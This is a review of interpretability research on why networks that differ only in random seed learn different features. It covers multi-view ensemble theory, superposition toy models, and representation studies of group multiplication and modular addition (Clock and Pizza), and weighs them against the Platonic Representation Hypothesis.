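For RSVC, Kondapaneni and colleagues took 33 minutes to extract ResNet-50's concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so repeating the extraction with ten new seeds would take about five and a half hours. They could then check whether the barbell concept reappears and whether ViT-S still fails to predict it.

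## Theory and small solved networks on why models learn different features

Retraining a network can show that a concept depends on the random seed, but not why training would leave out a useful feature. One theory is that a network stops learning features once it has enough of them to fit its training data. Another is that it doesn't have the capacity to represent them all. Researchers can test these theories on small networks they have reverse-engineered, because they know which features those networks compute and don't have to infer them from a similarity score.

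### Why training can stop at one feature

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied why an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, is more accurate than the individual networks. They trained ten copies of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied only the seed. The copies had a mean accuracy of 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%. Averaging would gain little if every copy made the same mistakes, so the copies had probably learned different features.

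The proposed explanation is that the data are "multi-view", meaning that each class has several features and any one of them is usually enough to recognise it. Most photographs of cars show the wheels, headlights and windows, but some angles hide one or more of these features.

Take the simplest case, with two classes and two features per class. Suppose that 80% of car photographs show both wheels and headlights, 10% show only wheels, and 10% show only headlights. Training then goes like this:

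1. The random starting weights happen to respond a little more to one feature, say wheels, and this lead grows.
2. The network soon recognises 90% of the cars by their wheels.
3. Those photographs almost stop affecting the weights. With the usual training loss, an example's influence is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. The factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. Most of the headlights are in these photographs, so the gradient for learning headlights fades too.
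4. The photographs with only headlights are too few to teach the feature. The network memorises them by their random details instead, and ends up with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new photographs.

The lead in step 1 grows quickly because, in the network that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, a neuron's output rises with the fourth power of a weak input, so its gradient rises with the cube. If a neuron at first responds twice as strongly to wheels as to headlights, its response to wheels grows eight times as fast.

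### The theorem

The formal version has k classes, where k is large, and two features per class, all at right angles. An input consists of k² patches. A few contain features, and the rest contain noise and faint traces of features. A fraction μ of inputs are "single-view", meaning that one of the two features for the correct class is nearly missing. The main setting has k^1.2/μ training examples, so about k^1.2 are single-view. With 1,000 classes, that would be only about four per class.

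The network has two layers and starts from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after training by gradient descent, with high probability:

- A single network fits the training data perfectly, and its error rate on new data is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ.
- An average of a modest number of independently trained networks has an error rate of at most 0.001μ.
- A new network of the same size, trained to match the average's outputs as well as the labels, also has an error rate of at most 0.001μ.

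A single network fails on about half of the single-view inputs because they show only the feature it didn't learn. In the car example, 20% of inputs are single-view (μ), so the error is 10%. The third result, knowledge distillation, shows that a network of the same size has room for both features, but it learns the second only if it needs that feature to match its training targets. Matching the average's outputs requires the second feature because those outputs contain more than the right answer. For example, a car's headlights might resemble a cat's eyes and slightly raise the score for "cat", and a network has to learn the headlights feature to reproduce that score.

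### How many features would differ

Suppose two networks each learn one of two features per class, at random and independently. With 1,000 classes, each network has 1,000 decisive features, and about half of them are absent from the other network. Allen-Zhu and Li get the same proportion by also assuming that a class's two features are about equally strong. If one feature of each pair were instead learned in 90% of runs, the expected share of absent features would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

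These absent features would also be important, since each is the only real evidence its network uses to identify a class. The theory therefore predicts that networks with the same architecture, data and accuracy will have important unique concepts.

Comparing networks within one class, as RSVC does, is a good way to detect features that only one network learns. Among the car photographs in the example, the presence of wheels and the presence of headlights have a correlation of −0.11, so a regression from a network that has learned only wheels would score about 0.11 for headlights. If half the photographs were of cars and half had neither feature, the correlation would be 0.80, and headlights would look like a feature that both networks had learned.

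The theorem doesn't guarantee such a low score, though. It shows that a network doesn't learn to classify by the second feature, but random starting weights can leave the network with a weak response to that feature, which a regression might detect.

### Signs of multiple views in real networks

Several experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li fit the theory. When they trained the ten ResNet-34s jointly as one large network, accuracy was only 68.9%, so the extra size didn't lead training to find the extra features. Averaging networks distilled from the ensemble added 2.0 points, while averaging the originals added 5.2, which makes sense if distillation had already taught the distilled networks many of the same features. On synthetic data without a multi-view structure, averaging barely helped.

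In another experiment, they fixed the early layers of a ResNet and trained new later layers on only an eighth of the channels (groups of neurons that each look for one pattern across the image). Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2% for one of these narrower networks. But an average of eight of them reached 78.2%, close to the 79.6% for eight networks that used every channel. This suggests that many different sets of features can lead to the right answer. It doesn't show that ordinary training ignores most of them, because the researchers removed the other channels.

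The most direct evidence is heatmaps showing that ten ResNet-34s rely on different parts of the same car photographs. Even these don't establish that one network lacks a feature, since a network can represent headlights but give them little weight.

The prediction that half of the features differ also looks too high for real classifiers, since Kondapaneni and colleagues found highly similar concepts in two ResNet-18s trained with different seeds. One likely reason is that the theory ties each feature to a single class. In real images, wheels also help to identify trucks and buses, so the gradient for wheels may persist after the network has learned to recognise cars by their headlights.

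### Limited room for features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the other possible cause with a network that compresses n features into m numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the features, h is the compressed version, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The loss is Σ I(x − x′)², where a feature's importance, I, sets how much its error counts.

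With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. It stored four when each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, and all five when each was absent from 90%. The network can store more features when they are rare because features that share a dimension interfere only when they occur together.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for two features and one dimension. Let each feature be present in a fraction p of inputs, independently, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. If the network drops the second feature and always guesses its average, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the two in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Storing both is better when

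p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

If the second feature is as important as the first, the network should store it when p is below 0.57. If it is a tenth as important, p has to be below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between dropping a feature and storing it.

When there were many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that toy models used nearly all of their capacity across 3,200 runs, so the number of dimensions limited how many features they learned.

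If two networks rank features in the same order, the larger one will have everything the smaller one has, plus some features from further down the list. The unique concepts would then all be in the larger network and would tend to be its least important ones. That fits RSVC's finding that most unique concepts are unimportant, but it doesn't explain the important exceptions very well. Those might be features that matter little on average but a great deal for one rare class. Training would give such features low priority, but RSVC measures importance class by class and could rate them highly.

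Real networks compute with their features as well as storing them, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" which of their results generalise to real networks.

### Networks that combine rearrangements

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on a task with several known solutions. In their main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and is trained to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one and then the other.

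Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. There are several basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations. The simplest, "sign", uses only 1 and −1 and records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another, "standard", uses 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that a network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

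trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest for the correct answer. Any representation that gives every rearrangement a different matrix is sufficient by itself, much like wheels or headlights.

Across 50 seeds, the networks learned different representations. The sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for "weak universality", where networks share general principles, and against "strong universality", where they share the same specific features.

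In one network that had learned the sign and standard representations, removing the standard representation's product ρ(a)ρ(b) from the activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that random guessing would give. Removing the sign representation's product raised the loss only to 0.0009. The researchers could recover the matrices for both learned representations from the activations, but not those for any representation the network had not learned.

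This nearly proves that a seed alone can produce an important unique concept. A network that learned a different representation instead of the standard one would lack a feature the first network needs. A regression between the two should also score near zero, because the matrix entries of different irreducible representations are uncorrelated across the 120 rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues didn't run that regression, though.

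Other researchers dispute how the networks reach their answers. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the simple sign representation. According to that paper, neurons respond to cosets, sets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to third place". *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concluded that both accounts correctly describe individual neurons but not how they work together. Its own explanation fails for some of the 100 networks it tested. The finding that different seeds lead to different representations is therefore more secure than the description of the algorithm.

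### The Clock and the Pizza

A second example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping back to 0 after 58. The networks usually placed the numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency f, the number t is at the angle 2πft/59. Neighbours on the circle are consecutive numbers when f = 1, and numbers seven apart when f = 17.

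Zhong and colleagues described two ways to add with such a circle. The "Clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying values from one input by values from the other. The "Pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle it is in. This method fails when the points are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

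Which algorithm a network learned depended on attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes. Networks tended towards Pizza when Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, and towards Clock when attention could vary with the input. Wider networks needed more attention to switch to Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular number patterns, and the researchers left the rest for later study.

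If networks followed the Clock and Pizza descriptions exactly, the similarity score would depend heavily on which layer was compared. Clock adds angles to get cos(2πf(a + b)/59), which has zero correlation with any weighted sum of Pizza's midpoint coordinates. One step later, Pizza computes approximately the same quantity multiplied by |cos(πf(a − b)/59)|, which has a correlation of about 0.90 with Clock's value. The concept would therefore seem unique if the comparison used Pizza's midpoints, but shared if it used the next step.

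### One algorithm with different features

Two replies from 2025 argue that these networks are more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes Clock and Pizza as versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

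Because 59 is prime, a network can't split the problem up exactly like this. Instead, neurons of a given frequency respond when the answer falls in a certain stretch of that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and a few together identify it. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (59 here). They found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks.

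*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the Clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally. The researchers downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network from the original study and examined neurons of the same frequency in the first layer after attention. In both networks, the activations before the non-linear step formed the same flat disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. The researchers also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The distributions of these pairs in the two kinds of transformer were only 0.02 apart, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions.

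This is strong evidence against two completely separate algorithms, but the networks are not identical. Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza network's score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, while the Clock network's depended on it much less. The first reply allows for quite different Clock and Pizza circuits within one general method, while the second says that even the circuits are nearly the same.

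A fourth type of network, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, learned a doughnut shape in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, so a regression can predict the disc perfectly from the doughnut. When a regression predicts one of the doughnut's coordinates from the disc, the correlation is at most 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

For unique concepts, the choice of frequencies matters more than the choice between Clock and Pizza. Networks of this kind typically learn three to seven frequencies, and a modulus of 59 offers 29. Because 59 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so none has a built-in advantage. If two networks each pick four at random, each frequency in one has a 4/29 ≈ 14% chance of being in the other, so on average about 86% would be missing. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so a regression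 on the other network's activations before the non-linear step would score close to zero for those frequencies. Most of each network's concepts would therefore be unique, including several important ones, even though both networks use the same algorithm.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that the starting weights can determine which frequency a neuron learns. If a neuron starts with several frequencies of equal strength, the one whose parts are initially best aligned comes to dominate. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, in which one feature gains a lead.

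McCracken and colleagues report that one-layer networks without learned number codes use every available frequency, so two such networks would share them all. Adding a layer or learned codes sharply reduces how many frequencies a network uses, and the researchers don't know why.

### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) predicts the opposite. Huh and colleagues propose that as models grow and improve, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They argue that varied tasks and data leave fewer workable solutions, that large networks are better at finding them, and that training favours simple ones.

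The first of these pressures, training on varied tasks, counteracts the fading gradient. A network trained only to recognise cars can rely on wheels, but learning headlights helps one that is also trained to match photographs with detailed captions. The small arithmetic networks are trained on just one task, so they face no such pressure. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) likewise argues that varied tasks are the main cause of convergence. It adds that Huh and colleagues themselves allow for divergence on specialised tasks if energy is limited.

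*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring whether different models place the same items close together. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which similarity between models increased with their size and performance.

But some of that increase comes from the measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used shuffled data to estimate how high each score would be by chance, and corrected for it. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise with model size then largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of overall similarity. It remained for measures of whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, though the distances between neighbours didn't become more similar across models.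 *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that measured similarity depends on the data used for the comparison, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

Two networks can agree about neighbours even if each relies on important concepts that the other lacks. For example, a network that recognises cars by their wheels and one that uses headlights will both place most cars near other cars. Agreement about neighbours could therefore keep increasing with scale while some unique concepts remain. The hypothesis does imply that such concepts should become rarer in larger models, but these tests don't measure how common they are.

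### How to test the theories in large models

Researchers could use RSVC or a similar method to test the theories' different predictions. If the fading gradient is the cause, two large networks that differ only in seed should each have important concepts that the other lacks, and distilling both from the same ensemble should remove many of these differences. If the cause is how much room a network has, widening it should add concepts, most of them unimportant, and a regression should predict the smaller network's concepts from the larger network's better than it predicts the larger's from the smaller's.

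None of the studies of these theories ran such a test on large models. Allen-Zhu and Li measured accuracy in image classifiers but didn't extract individual concepts to compare between networks. Their argument also depends on the network fitting its training data almost perfectly, which large language models generally don't do. The gradient might still shrink for words that a language model already predicts confidently, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

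Researchers also have a harder time identifying what a large model is missing. Chughtai and colleagues could tell which representations each network had left out because they had a complete list of the possible ones, and they suggest that a similar "periodic table" of features might exist for real tasks. Without such a table, researchers can find only the features that at least one of their networks has learned.
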